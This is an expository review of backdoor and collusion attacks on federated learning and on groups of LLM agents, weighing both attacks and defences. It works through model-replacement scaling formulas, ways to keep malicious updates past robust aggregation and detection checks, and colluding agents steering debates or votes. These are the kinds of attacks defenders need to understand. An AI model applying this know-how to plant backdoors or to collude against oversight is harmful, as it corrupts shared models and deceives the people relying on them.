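# Backdoors and consensus manipulation by colluding participants in federated learning and groups of LLM agents

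## How a shared model or a group answer is made, and who can corrupt it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates into the next version of the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training material but too private to upload. Google's Gboard keyboard now uses the method, and there are proposals to use it for reinsurance, drug discovery and medical records.

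Large language models can also work jointly without any training. An LLM agent is a language model that exchanges messages or uses tools to carry out a task, and developers sometimes give several agents the same question to get one shared answer. A federated learning server cannot inspect the data on a phone, and an agent likewise cannot check where another agent's argument came from. Both settings are therefore vulnerable to dishonest participants, who may collude by coordinating their actions. The colluders may even be a single attacker using many accounts, known as Sybil identities.

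### One round of federated learning

The server begins a round by picking some clients at random and sending them the current parameters, w. Each client runs a few passes of training over its own examples and returns its update Δ, the difference between the parameters it ended with and the ones it received. The server then applies an aggregation rule. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, call federated averaging, or FedAvg, the most widely used rule. It is a weighted average in which a client with more examples counts for more. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, write it in a form equivalent to this, for m selected clients:

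w′ = w + η · (n₁Δ₁ + n₂Δ₂ + … + nₘΔₘ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Here n is a client's number of training examples, and η is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the model moves in one round. A real model has millions of parameters or more, and the server does the same sum for each. Take a single parameter that stands at 0.500, with η = 1 and three clients:

| Client | Examples (n) | Update (Δ) | n × Δ |
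|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | +0.10 | +10 |
| B | 300 | −0.02 | −6 |
| C | 600 | +0.05 | +30 |
| Total | 1,000 | | +34 |

The parameter moves by 34/1,000 to 0.534. The server sends out the updated value with the rest of the model, draws a new sample of clients and starts again.

The server takes everything in the table except the last column on trust from the clients. If A claimed 9,100 examples instead of its 100, the parameter would move by 0.093. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks and defences, prevents this by giving every client the same weight, so the three updates above move the parameter by 0.043 however many examples A claims. With equal weights, A can still choose the size of its update. If it sent +3.00, the parameter would move by 1.01, and B and C could do almost nothing about it in that round. Robust aggregation rules address this by tolerating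 a limited number of arbitrary updates.

The harm one bad client can do depends on the size of the federation. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "cross-device" training, on phones and similar hardware, from "cross-silo" training, among organisations. A typical phone federation has between a million and ten billion devices. The server selects 50 to 5,000 of them for each of 500 to 10,000 rounds, so any given phone will probably take part only once. A cross-silo federation has 2 to 100 members, such as hospitals or banks, whose identities are known and most of which take part in every round. One dishonest bank could therefore do much more harm than one dishonest phone, whose effect may be negligible. However, *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that contracts and professionally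 maintained software make a bank or hospital an unlikely attacker.

### Backdoors, and how they differ from sabotage

A backdoor makes a model behave as an attacker chooses, but only when the input contains a trigger. *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier. The attacker puts a small yellow square in the corner of some training images and relabels them "speed limit". The trained model then classifies ordinary signs correctly but labels any sign with the square "speed limit".

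A trigger can also be a feature that already occurs in ordinary inputs. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes "semantic" backdoors, which make an image classifier label every car with a racing stripe as a bird, or make a keyboard model complete a certain sentence with the attacker's word. Unlike the yellow square, which someone has to paste onto an image, a racing stripe can appear in a stranger's photograph without the attacker's involvement.

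Researchers describe a backdoored model with two numbers. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears, but studies measure it differently, so the same rate can describe quite different models. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review with its own re-tests, add the trigger to test inputs from outside the attacker's target class and measure the fraction that the model assigns to that class. If inputs from the target class were included, a clean model would score about 10% on ten classes of equal size, simply for recognising that class. Sun and colleagues add no trigger pattern and measure the share of handwritten 7s from a few chosen writers that the model classifies as 1s. Dao and colleagues average the rate over the last 30 rounds of an attack and also give the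 highest value from any round.

Sabotage, which the literature calls an untargeted attack, aims to lower the model's accuracy across the board or to stop training from converging. Sun and colleagues consider it easier to notice than a backdoor, because overall performance falls, whereas a defender looking for a backdoor rarely knows what the attacker is after. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue, however, that mild sabotage is also hard to notice, because a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy has no way of knowing that it could have reached 85%.

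A backdoor can pass pre-release testing more easily than sabotage. Avent and colleagues describe a usual process in which engineers evaluate the model on held-out clients, compare it with its predecessor on live users and roll it out in stages. A backdoored model with intact clean accuracy can pass all these checks unless a tester happens to try the trigger. Findings about sabotage therefore may not apply to backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues found federated learning highly robust in practice, but they tested untargeted attacks, and Avent and colleagues warn that defences against those often fail against backdoors.

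### How LLM agents reach a joint answer

LLM agents reach a group answer by combining text instead of the numbers a server combines in federated learning. Three arrangements are common. In a debate, each agent proposes an answer, reads what the others wrote and revises, usually over several rounds. In a majority vote, each agent submits an answer and the most common one wins. In an advisory arrangement, several agents report to a lead agent, which alone decides. Designers also combine these arrangements, for example by ending a debate with a vote.

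Voting is the easiest method to analyze. Suppose five agents choose between answers X and Y, X is right, and two colluding agents always vote Y. If the three honest agents all vote X, X wins by three to two. If one of them makes a mistake, Y wins by three to two. Two dishonest agents who didn't coordinate on the same wrong answer might have needed more than one mistake by the honest agents. When the honest agents settle on the answer the attacker wants, the result is an imposed answer. If the group instead requires four votes out of five, a single mistake by an honest agent no longer lets the colluders win, but they can prevent the group from ever reaching four votes, which is called blocked agreement. For formal protocols, theory gives an exact limit on how many Byzantine participants a group can withstand. These participants may deviate from the protocol in any way and coordinate with one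 another.

In a debate, unlike a silent vote, a dishonest agent can change honest agents' votes before they are counted. In the position paper *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe how a false claim can spread even without an attacker, when one agent invents a fact, the others accept it, and each repetition makes it harder to dislodge. They also point out that the order of speaking can change the result even when the agents start from identical information. An attacker might exploit either effect. If a lead agent decides after hearing from advisers, a corrupt lead agent can choose the answer itself, whereas a corrupt adviser has to persuade the lead agent, possibly against other advisers.

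### From one bad answer to a bad model

An answer that colluding agents impose on a group does harm once, when somebody acts on it, and doesn't affect the next question unless the agents store it. A backdoor in a model's parameters, by contrast, is in every copy of the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. With a backdoor, every car that runs the model misreads the advertisement without further work from the attacker, who would otherwise have to alter hundreds of billboards.

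Further honest training may gradually erase a backdoor, so studies also report persistence, which is how long the backdoor survives after malicious updates stop. Dao and colleagues count the rounds for which the attack success rate stays above 50%. Lian and colleagues say persistence must be measured only from the last malicious update. A high success rate while the attacker is still sending updates shows that the model is exposed, but not how long the backdoor would last.

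A manipulated answer can corrupt other models, because developers train models on the output of other models. Hu and colleagues describe a common method in which a "teacher" model writes responses and a "student" model trains on them, so a manipulated conversation can become training data. A panel of models may also label training data by deciding which of two responses is better, or which class an example belongs to, and the label they agree on becomes the target for the next model. Colluders who control the panel's decisions can therefore train the student to give their chosen answer, perhaps through thousands of examples.

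The remaining route is to average the parameters of separately trained models, which needs neither text nor labels. McMahan and colleagues tried this with pairs of small digit recognisers, each trained on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the two models had started from different random parameters, but it did clearly better on the full training set than either model alone when they had started from the same ones. FedAvg meets the condition of a shared starting point in every round, since all clients begin from the same w. People who adapt the same published language model and then merge the results meet it too. Experiments are needed to find out what averaging does to a backdoor in one of the original models.

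### What an attacker may control

In federated learning, an attacker can act only through the devices he controls. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that he controls the local data, the training settings and the parameters he sends back, and that he can change tactics from round to round. He does not control the aggregation rule or the training of honest clients. Many studies assume a weaker attacker. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training examples, and the device's unmodified software computes the update. In model poisoning, he sets the update directly.

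According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, earlier studies of sabotage let the attacker control 20% to 50% of clients, far more than is realistic. For an app with a billion installations, even 25% would mean 250 million phones. The paper, two of whose four authors work at Google, puts the realistic ceiling at 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device. These ceilings are informed estimates based on surveys and discussion among experts, and nobody has measured them. They also assume that the operator keeps out Sybil identities. Even 0.01% of a billion is 100,000 phones, which fits the view of Bagdasaryan and colleagues that no one can guarantee that a federation of millions is free of malicious participants.

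An attacker can use a client it controls only in rounds for which the server selects that client. Some experiments guarantee selection, either of all attackers in every round or of one attacker at fixed intervals. Others have the server draw clients at random without replacement, so the number of attackers in a round follows a hypergeometric distribution. Sun and colleagues compared a fixed schedule with random selection on handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, 30 of whom took part in each round. With 3.3% of clients malicious, the fixed schedule puts exactly one attacker in each round. Random selection gives the same average, but more than a third of rounds contain no attacker and about a quarter contain two or more. The attack was slightly more effective under the fixed schedule.

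The choice therefore changes little for a lone attacker. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) justifies a fixed schedule by assuming that a round never contains more than one attacker, which also rules out collusion within a round. For colluders who must act together, the choice is close to decisive. If four of 100 clients are attackers and each round selects ten clients at random, all four land in the same round about once in 18,700 rounds, which is longer than a typical training run. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients gets at least four into the same round less than 1% of the time.

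Lian and colleagues report that the first image experiments with a split trigger, in which each malicious client trains on a different piece of the trigger, made every attacker take part in every round of the repeated attacks. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) calls a fixed number of attackers per round unrealistic, because a server that cannot tell malicious clients from honest ones cannot choose a set number of them. When Dao and colleagues switched to random selection, the split trigger became much less effective, and it recovered when they restored conditions like the original ones. Forced participation is a fair assumption for a small federation of organisations, where everybody takes part in every round.

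Attackers also differ in how much of the model they can see. A selected client receives the current model, so an attacker who has broken into that client can read every parameter, though this copy goes out of date once the server stops selecting the client. Someone who feeds bad data to an app may not see the model being trained at all. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that protects clients' privacy, the server can recover only the combined update, so it cannot trace an odd contribution to its sender.

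Colluders also differ in how they can communicate. Avent and colleagues distinguish those who coordinate within one round from those who pass information to clients that the server will select later. Some attacks only require colluders to agree beforehand who trains on which piece of the trigger. Others require them to exchange information every round, so they need a side channel and must be online at the same time. LLM agents can coordinate more easily because they usually all take part from start to finish and exchange messages as part of their task. Colluders among them can follow a plan made in advance or signal to one another in open discussion.

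### What each kind of evidence can establish

Researchers can prove that an aggregation rule or a voting protocol withstands a given number of dishonest participants if certain assumptions hold. Many proofs for federated learning assume that clients' data are alike, which they seldom are. Most researchers have no fleet of phones to test on, so they use simulations. These can show that an attack works under stated conditions, and researchers can change one condition at a time, but simulations can't show how often anyone mounts the attack. Re-testing a result can show whether it came from the claimed cause or from something else in the set-up, such as the forced participation above or a programming error. Only observation of deployed systems can show that an attack has happened outside a laboratory. When observers find no attack, the result is hard to interpret, because a successful backdoor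 leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged.

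## What theory says about averaging updates from dishonest clients

One oversized update can dominate a plain average, as client A's did in the earlier example, and its sender can choose the exact result. Suppose five clients with equal weight report changes to one parameter. Four are honest and send +0.03, +0.04, +0.06 and +0.07, which average +0.05. If the fifth sends +3.00, the average of all five is +0.64. To make the average exactly −1, it sends −5.20, which brings the sum to −5. The fifth client has to estimate the honest total to do this, but late in training honest updates are small, so a rough estimate is good enough.

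Unequal weights don't solve the problem, because an attacker with a small weight can send a proportionally larger update. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) proves that no linear combination of updates withstands even one Byzantine participant.

### Rules that limit outliers

The coordinate-wise median is computed by sorting the clients' values for each parameter separately and taking the middle one. In the example above, the sorted values are 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.07 and 3.00, so the median is 0.06, and it would stay 0.06 however large a value the attacker sent. The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter, but the server discards the k highest and k lowest values and averages the rest. With k = 1, the result is 0.057.

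Each update can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. A distant malicious update has no more influence on it than a nearby one, because a small step directly towards either shortens the distance to that update by the same amount.

Krum returns the single client update with the smallest total distance to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of updates and f is the number of attackers the server plans for. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several updates with small totals.

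| Rule | Dishonest clients tolerated | Out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | none | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | fewer than half | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | up to k, the number cut from each end | 9 at most |
| Geometric median | fewer than half | 9 |
| Krum | f, provided that 2f + 2 < n | 8 |

A rule tolerates attackers if they cannot move its result arbitrarily far from the honest updates. No rule can guarantee this once half the clients are dishonest. If ten clients send 0 and ten send 1,000, the server cannot tell which ten are lying. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* also proves that training with Krum converges, because the update Krum chooses points, on average, in the same direction as an honest one. The proof assumes that every honest client's update is a noisy estimate of the same correct direction.

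The limits apply to each round separately, so random selection can pick more dishonest clients than they allow. Suppose 20% of a large federation is dishonest and the server draws ten clients per round. Krum can be set to tolerate at most three attackers, but about one round in eight contains four or more. If 5% are dishonest, about one round in 970 does.

### Colluders who stay inside the honest spread

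Robust aggregation rules are much weaker against attackers who don't send outliers. Suppose five honest clients send 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09, so their mean and median are both 0.05. Two colluders each send 0.08, which is within the honest range but raises the median to 0.07 and the mean to about 0.059.

| Rule | Result | Shift from 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.059 | 0.009 |
| Trimmed mean, two cut from each end | 0.067 | 0.017 |
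| Median | 0.070 | 0.020 |
| Krum, planning for two attackers | 0.080 | 0.030 |

Every robust rule does worse than the plain average here. The median moves from the third honest value to the fourth, however slightly the colluders depart from normal. Krum picks a colluder's value because the two colluding updates are identical, so the distance between them is zero. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) attack Krum the same way, by having all the malicious clients send one identical update.

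*A Little Is Enough*, by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), turns this weakness into a general attack. The colluders train honestly on their own data to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter across clients. They then all send the mean shifted by the same number of standard deviations, keeping the shift small enough that they and the honest clients beyond their value form a majority. With 50 clients, ten colluders need 16 honest clients beyond their value to reach a majority of 26. If honest values follow a bell curve, 16 of the 40 are more than 0.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the colluders can shift by that much. With 24 colluders, they need only two honest clients beyond their value and can shift by 1.4 standard deviations.

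No rule can remove such shifts completely. If a tenth of the clients in a very large federation are dishonest, they can make the full set of values look exactly as it would if the honest centre were 0.28 standard deviations away and other clients were lying. The server cannot distinguish the two cases, so its estimate must be wrong by at least 0.14 standard deviations in one of them. The median is never wrong by more than that, so for a single parameter no rule has a smaller worst-case error. When clients have more training examples, their updates are less scattered, so the error is smaller in absolute terms.

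A shift this small matters because a model has so many parameters. Fenaux and colleagues point out that minor changes in the parameters' medians add up to move the whole model far in the attacker's direction. The colluders can also push the same way every round, whereas honest clients' random errors tend to cancel out.

### When honest clients have different data

These guarantees are weaker when honest clients send different updates because their data differ. Suppose eight of ten clients send 0 and two send +1. If the two are attackers, the honest average is 0. If the two are honest clients with unusual data and two of the other eight are attackers, the honest average is 2/8, or +0.25. The server sees the same updates in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least 0.125 in one of them. This minimum error grows in proportion to the difference between clients, and more training data doesn't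 reduce it, because the difference isn't noise.

The median and Krum return 0 here and so ignore the unusual clients. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) saw this in *Attack of the Tails* when they trained an image classifier. They gave photographs of Southwest Airlines planes to an attacker, who labelled them "truck", and to ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of the honest clients appeared in the same round.

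In another test, one honest client among 90 had 588 extra pictures of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum kept the attacker's backdoor out of the model, but it also rejected this client's updates, and the model was poor at recognising WOW planes. Without a defence, the model learned from the honest client but also learned the backdoor. A hospital with unusual patients might have the same problem in a federation that uses Krum. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues add that attackers can exploit such differences in clients' data to disguise their updates.

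### Why a small parameter error can still hide a backdoor

A backdoor is possible even when the aggregation rule keeps every parameter close to its honest value. For example, suppose a simple classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "truck" if the total is positive. The attacker's trigger is a patch of 100 white pixels where ordinary images are black. Colluders raise each of the 100 corresponding weights by 0.02, the amount by which two of them moved the median above. An ordinary image keeps its old score because black pixels have the value 0. White pixels have the value 1, so the trigger adds 100 × 0.02 = 2 to the score, enough to turn −1 into +1.

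Guarantees about average accuracy have the same gap, because a backdoor with a rare trigger hardly affects it.

### The theorems of "Attack of the Tails"

Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for neural networks. They start from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a trained model misclassifies them. Their main theorem shows that if a model has adversarial examples, then under one condition a small change to its weights can also give it a backdoor.

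The theorem covers fully connected networks with ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero, and with weight matrices of norm at most 1. Let E be the set of inputs the attacker wants misclassified, and suppose that altering each of them by less than ε would make the network give the attacker's answer. The attacker wants the same effect without altering the inputs, so he changes the weights of one layer. For each input in E, the new layer must produce the output that the altered input would have caused. For each ordinary training example, it must produce the same output as before. These requirements are linear equations in the layer's weights. They have a solution if the signals entering the layer are linearly independent across all the examples, and the smallest solution changes the weights by at most

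ε · √|E| / ρ

Here |E| is the number of inputs in E, and ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of signals, which is close to zero when the layer can barely distinguish some of the examples. A matching lower bound shows that the weights must change more when the attacker's inputs resemble ordinary ones. This gives attackers a reason to use "edge cases", inputs that are natural but too rare to appear in training or test data.

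The condition is hard to meet because linear independence requires the layer to have at least as many inputs as there are examples. One image classifier in the paper is trained on 50,000 images, but its fully connected layers take only 512 inputs each. The paper concludes that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, which remains an open problem. The proof supports this conclusion only where the condition holds, and it shows only that suitable weights exist, not that colluders can get them past an aggregation rule.

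Detecting a backdoor can be hard even for a defender who has the trained network and a function that gives the correct answer for every input. Checking whether the two ever differ is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The proof turns a logic puzzle with yes-or-no variables into a network whose output is above zero for some input only if the puzzle has a solution. This result concerns the worst case, so a particular backdoor may still be easy to find.

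The other result is that backdoors can occupy regions so small that a gradient-based search will almost certainly miss them. The proof compares two networks that both output zero nearly everywhere, so a search that starts outside the backdoor has no gradient to follow. In the preprint, the backdoor consists of all inputs whose average value is at least 1/2, but the proof assumes that input values are uniformly random between 0 and 1, so half of all inputs qualify. Raising the threshold to 3/4 repairs the argument and makes the region's share of all inputs at most e^(−n/8) for n input values. For an image of 784 pixels, that is less than one in 10⁴². Real photographs aren't uniformly random, so this result too proves only that such cases exist.

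The experiments provide better evidence about real training. Wang and colleagues planted edge-case backdoors in five simulated federations. Besides the Southwest planes, they used 7s from old Swedish church records labelled "1", positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos labelled "negative", pictures of people in traditional Cretan dress, and unflattering sentences about Athens. They measured attack success as the share of held-out edge cases that received the attacker's label. The test set for the planes had 196 images, made by rotating 49 photographs.

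An attacker who took part once every ten rounds and kept each update close to the current model could get past all the tested defences, including Krum and a geometric-median rule. Krum made the attack stronger when it selected the malicious update, because it then discarded all the honest ones. Data poisoning alone failed against Krum. All attacks became weaker when honest clients held some of the same rare images with correct labels, although the backdoor was still fairly effective when the images were split evenly. The attackers worked independently, so the experiments don't measure what collusion adds.

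### Clipping, noise and the CRFL certificate

Clipping limits how far any client can move the model in one round. If an update is longer than a threshold C, the server shrinks it to length C and keeps its direction. With m equally weighted clients, f colluders can then move the average by at most f·C/m per round. The limit applies to each round separately, so colluders who return in later rounds can keep pushing the model in the same direction. The server can also add random noise to the model to mask changes too small for clipping to affect. The noise also degrades what the model has learned from honest clients. Wang and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy on Southwest planes more than overall accuracy.

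*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents a defence that uses clipping and noise and has a provable guarantee. The server averages the updates, then clips the parameters of the resulting model and adds Gaussian noise, in every round but the last. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and takes a majority vote of their predictions on each test input. If the vote is clear enough, the server reports the winning class and a certified radius. If the attackers changed each poisoned training example by less than this radius, the reported class is guaranteed to be the same as it would have been without the attack, though it may still be wrong.

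For R identical attackers, the formula simplifies to

radius = σ · √(K / 2H) / (L · R · S)

σ is the noise in the round of the attack, and K grows with the winner's lead in the vote. L measures how strongly the training signal reacts to changes in the data. S is one attacker's strength, the product of its weight in the average, the factor by which it scales its update, its number of local training steps, its learning rate and the poisoned share of its data. H stands for honest training after the attack and lies between 0 and 1. Since R is in the denominator, two colluders halve the radius and ten reduce it to a tenth.

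With the default settings for handwritten digits (σ = 0.01, L = 4.12, S = 0.00075 and one attacker), the certificate's radius is only about 1.99, even if the vote is unanimous. If pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, switching three pixels from black to white is a change of size √3, or about 1.73, and switching four is a change of size 2. The certificate therefore covers a trigger that switches three pixels but not four. With two attackers, it doesn't cover even one switched pixel. The trigger in the experiments was fainter, with a size of 0.1.

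In principle, H falls towards zero as honest training continues, and the radius grows without limit. With these settings, however, each honest round multiplies H by a number so close to 1 that H barely falls over any realistic amount of training. Xie and colleagues found that the largest radius did not grow when they trained for longer, and they attributed this to numerical issues.

The proof requires a convex loss function, which simple models such as logistic regression have but deep networks don't. The paper tests only logistic regression. The proof also assumes that all the attackers strike once, in the same round, behave honestly afterwards, and produce their updates by ordinary training on altered data, followed by scaling. The server cannot observe R or the scaling factor, so it has to assume values for them. If an attacker scales by 100 instead of the assumed 10, the true radius is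 a tenth of the reported one. The theorem counts a changed label as part of the size of the backdoor, but the experiments calculate L as if labels stayed the same, even though the attackers changed them.

More noise gives a larger radius but a less accurate model. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* reports that adding enough noise to cover a stronger attack's trigger stopped the attack but severely reduced accuracy.

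### Combining two kinds of defence

*Hammer and Anvil* argues that no single kind of defence stops every attack. The paper sorts attacks by δ, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Robust aggregation and outlier detection should catch attacks with a large δ. Attacks with a small δ should leave a weak backdoor, which the server can remove by training the model further on a small set of clean data. The paper conjectures that some pair of defences covers every value of δ.

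To test this, they simulated 20 clients training an image classifier and gave the attacker far more knowledge than a real one would have, including access to every honest update before he sent his own. They then added the clean-data step to existing defences, including FLAME and Multi-Metrics. FLAME groups updates by direction, then clips them and adds noise. Multi-Metrics scores updates by several distance measures at once. The table gives the number of malicious clients it took to break each defence. The last column gives the attack success rate at that number or, if the defence held, with eight malicious clients, the most they tried.

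| Defence | Broken alone by | Broken with clean-data step by | Attack success rate with that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | not broken by 8 | 14% |
| Krum | 1 | not broken by 8 | 27% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | not broken by 8 | 36% |
| Clipping | 1 | 4 | 68% |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 2 | 85% |

Fenaux and colleagues call the first three combinations undefeated, but they count an attack as a failure if its success rate stays below 50%. A trigger that works in 36% of cases would still be useful to many attackers. Most older attacks that didn't adapt to the defence reached only 3% to 4% against the same combinations. With these three defences, the model was also only 75% to 80% accurate, compared with 85% for an undefended model under the same number of attackers.

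The theory is largely informal. It claims that every robust aggregation rule removes all backdoors above some value of δ, yet the paper's own attack on the median of group averages uses hugely enlarged updates and succeeds with two clients. The claim could hold if δ were measured after the rule has limited the updates, but the definition measures it before. A single distance also leaves out direction, and two equally distant updates can have very different effects on a trigger. The attacks on the combined defences were designed to beat the first defence and assumed to be the best against the pair as well, but an attacker who trained a backdoor specifically to survive the clean-data step might do better. The experiments are good evidence that combining defences helps, but they cover only small image models and a server that has its own clean data.

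### What secure aggregation hides

Most of these defences require the server to see individual updates, and secure aggregation prevents that. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each update then looks random to the server, but the random numbers cancel in the total. In the five-client example at the start of this section, the server would learn only that the total was 3.20, the same total that five honest clients would produce if each sent 0.64. With only the total, the server couldn't compute a median, trim the extremes or find the nearest neighbours that Krum needs.

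Clipping can still be used if clients prove that their updates are short enough. Fenaux and colleagues note that clients can do this efficiently with zero-knowledge proofs, which demonstrate a fact about an update without revealing it. Defences that work on the combined model can also be used, including further training on clean data and CRFL's combination of clipping and noise. In the *Hammer and Anvil* experiments, however, one malicious client out of 20 could break either clipping or clean-data training when used alone, and four could break the two together.

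## Experiments that plant a backdoor through client updates

Averaging dilutes a backdoor. If one client in ten trains on poisoned examples and returns an ordinary update, the other nine move the model back towards correct behaviour. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the shared model soon lost a backdoor planted this way, and that the attacker had to take part often to make any progress. In a paper first posted in 2018, they introduced model replacement, in which the attacker enlarges the malicious update by as much as averaging would shrink it.

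### Model replacement

Let w be the current parameters and x the parameters of a backdoored model that the attacker has trained on his own device. He wants the server's next model to equal x. Under FedAvg, his update counts in proportion to his share of the round's training examples, n out of N, and the server multiplies the average by η. Late in training, honest updates are small and largely cancel out. If he treats their sum as zero, he should send

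Δ = γ · (x − w), where γ = N / (η · n)

Client A in the first section's table has 100 of the 1,000 examples, and η is 1, so γ is 10. Suppose A wants to move the parameter from 0.500 to 0.700. It sends ten times the difference, +2.00, which averaging shrinks to +0.20. B and C add 0.024 between them, so the parameter ends up at 0.724. If A could predict their updates, it would send +1.76 and reach 0.700 exactly.

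Colluders need less scaling because they hold more of the data between them. If A and B work together, they hold 400 of the 1,000 examples, so γ falls to 2.5 and each sends only +0.50. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, attackers who were in the same round split the update this way. The server divided by the total number of clients instead of the number in the round, which made γ 100 in both tasks. An attacker who doesn't know the right factor can raise it each round until the backdoor works, and factors well below 100 were also effective.

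One task used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers divided 50,000 of them unevenly among 100 clients, and the server picked ten clients at random each round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a striped wall. Only the attacker had pictures of these cars. One malicious update in one round raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without changing accuracy on ordinary images, whereas data poisoning alone failed. The success rate then dropped, recovered and slowly declined over the remaining rounds.

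Two features of this test favoured the attacker. The researchers measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of three held-out pictures, which is weak evidence of how the backdoor would work on new cars. The server also moved the model only a tenth of the way towards the average of the local models in each round, so honest clients probably erased the backdoor more slowly than they would have under ordinary FedAvg.

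The other task was predicting the next word in posts by 83,293 Reddit users, 100 of whom took part in each round. The attacker chose the opening of a sentence and the word that the model should suggest after it. With 0.01% of clients, or about eight, the attacker reached a mean success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. Under random selection, those eight clients would together be selected about once in 100 rounds on average, and the expected mean success rate could not exceed about 36% even if the backdoor never faded. The selection schedule in this test therefore probably favored the attacker. Data poisoning needed far more clients for the same effect, though the paper gives the number as 400 in one place and as 2.5%, or about 2,000, in another.

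Backdoors planted in the earliest rounds disappeared quickly, because updates from honest clients are still large then. Those planted after round 1,000 of a 10,000-round run tended to last. A single update could carry ten word-prediction backdoors, each with a success rate of at least 90%, and reduced accuracy on ordinary text by less than 1%.

Clipping updates removes much of the benefit of scaling them. With 1,000 clients per round and a server that clipped updates and added noise, the attack still worked for some sentences if the attacker controlled 5% of the clients in the round. Making the model complete one phrase about food with "amazing" took an update of length 37, while the rarer "delicious" took 53 and "palatable" 90. The same clipping threshold can therefore stop one backdoor and let another through. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game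 Theory* (2026) considers model replacement less realistic than slow poisoning over many rounds. Later attackers still scaled their updates, but only up to the clipping threshold.

### Optimising for the attack and for stealth together

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) studied a single malicious client that tried to make the model classify one particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker without being detected. The attack used no trigger, so it was a targeted error and not strictly a backdoor. Ten clients trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and all ten took part in every round.

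The server could check whether an update lowered accuracy on held-out data and how far it lay from the other updates. When the attacker simply multiplied his update by ten, the model misclassified the sandal within a few rounds, but either check could have exposed him. The researchers then had him minimise a sum of three terms:

λ · (error on the chosen picture) + (error on ordinary data) + ρ · (distance from the previous round's average honest update)

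The second term protects accuracy and the third keeps the update close to normal. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, the update passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds. It passed in almost every round when the attacker alternated between an enlarged step towards the misclassification and ten steps to reduce the other two terms. By round 4, the model gave the wrong label with a confidence of 0.88. This rose to 1.00 if the attacker also predicted what the other clients would send.

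The same approach worked against robust aggregation. Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. Under the coordinate-wise median, the attacker did not need to scale the update, and the model was about 90% confident in the wrong label in 11 of 14 rounds. By contrast, adding 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal to the attacker's training data had no effect on the shared model when the attacker did not scale the update.

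The two groups criticised each other's methods. Bhagoji and colleagues argued that replacing the whole model is ineffective before training has converged. In a later version of their paper, Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected that an error learned through boosted training fades quickly, so the attacker must take part in every round, and that the method fails on large networks. The experiments fit both criticisms, since backdoors planted early faded quickly and the attacker in the main sandal test took part in every round.

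### "Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?"

Sun and colleagues tested model replacement under conditions less favourable to the attacker. Their handwritten digits came from real writers, so the differences between clients were natural. Honest clients could also hold correctly labelled examples of the 7s that the attacker wanted the model to classify as 1s, whereas in the car experiments no honest client had pictures that could correct the backdoor.

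The main attack tried to make the model misread 7s written by 30 people, about 300 images in total. It worked when 3.3% of the 3,383 clients (about 112) were malicious, but was much weaker at 0.33% (about 11). According to the paper, the attack begins to weaken when the malicious share falls to about 1%. Targeting 7s by 50 writers was also harder than targeting 7s by 10, because the attacker had to change the model's behaviour on more varied images and honest clients held more correct examples.

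Clipping updates to a length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2, so this threshold changed few of them. With 30 clients in the round, one attacker could move the model by only about 0.1. A threshold of 5 was too loose on its own but worked better when the server also added a little noise.

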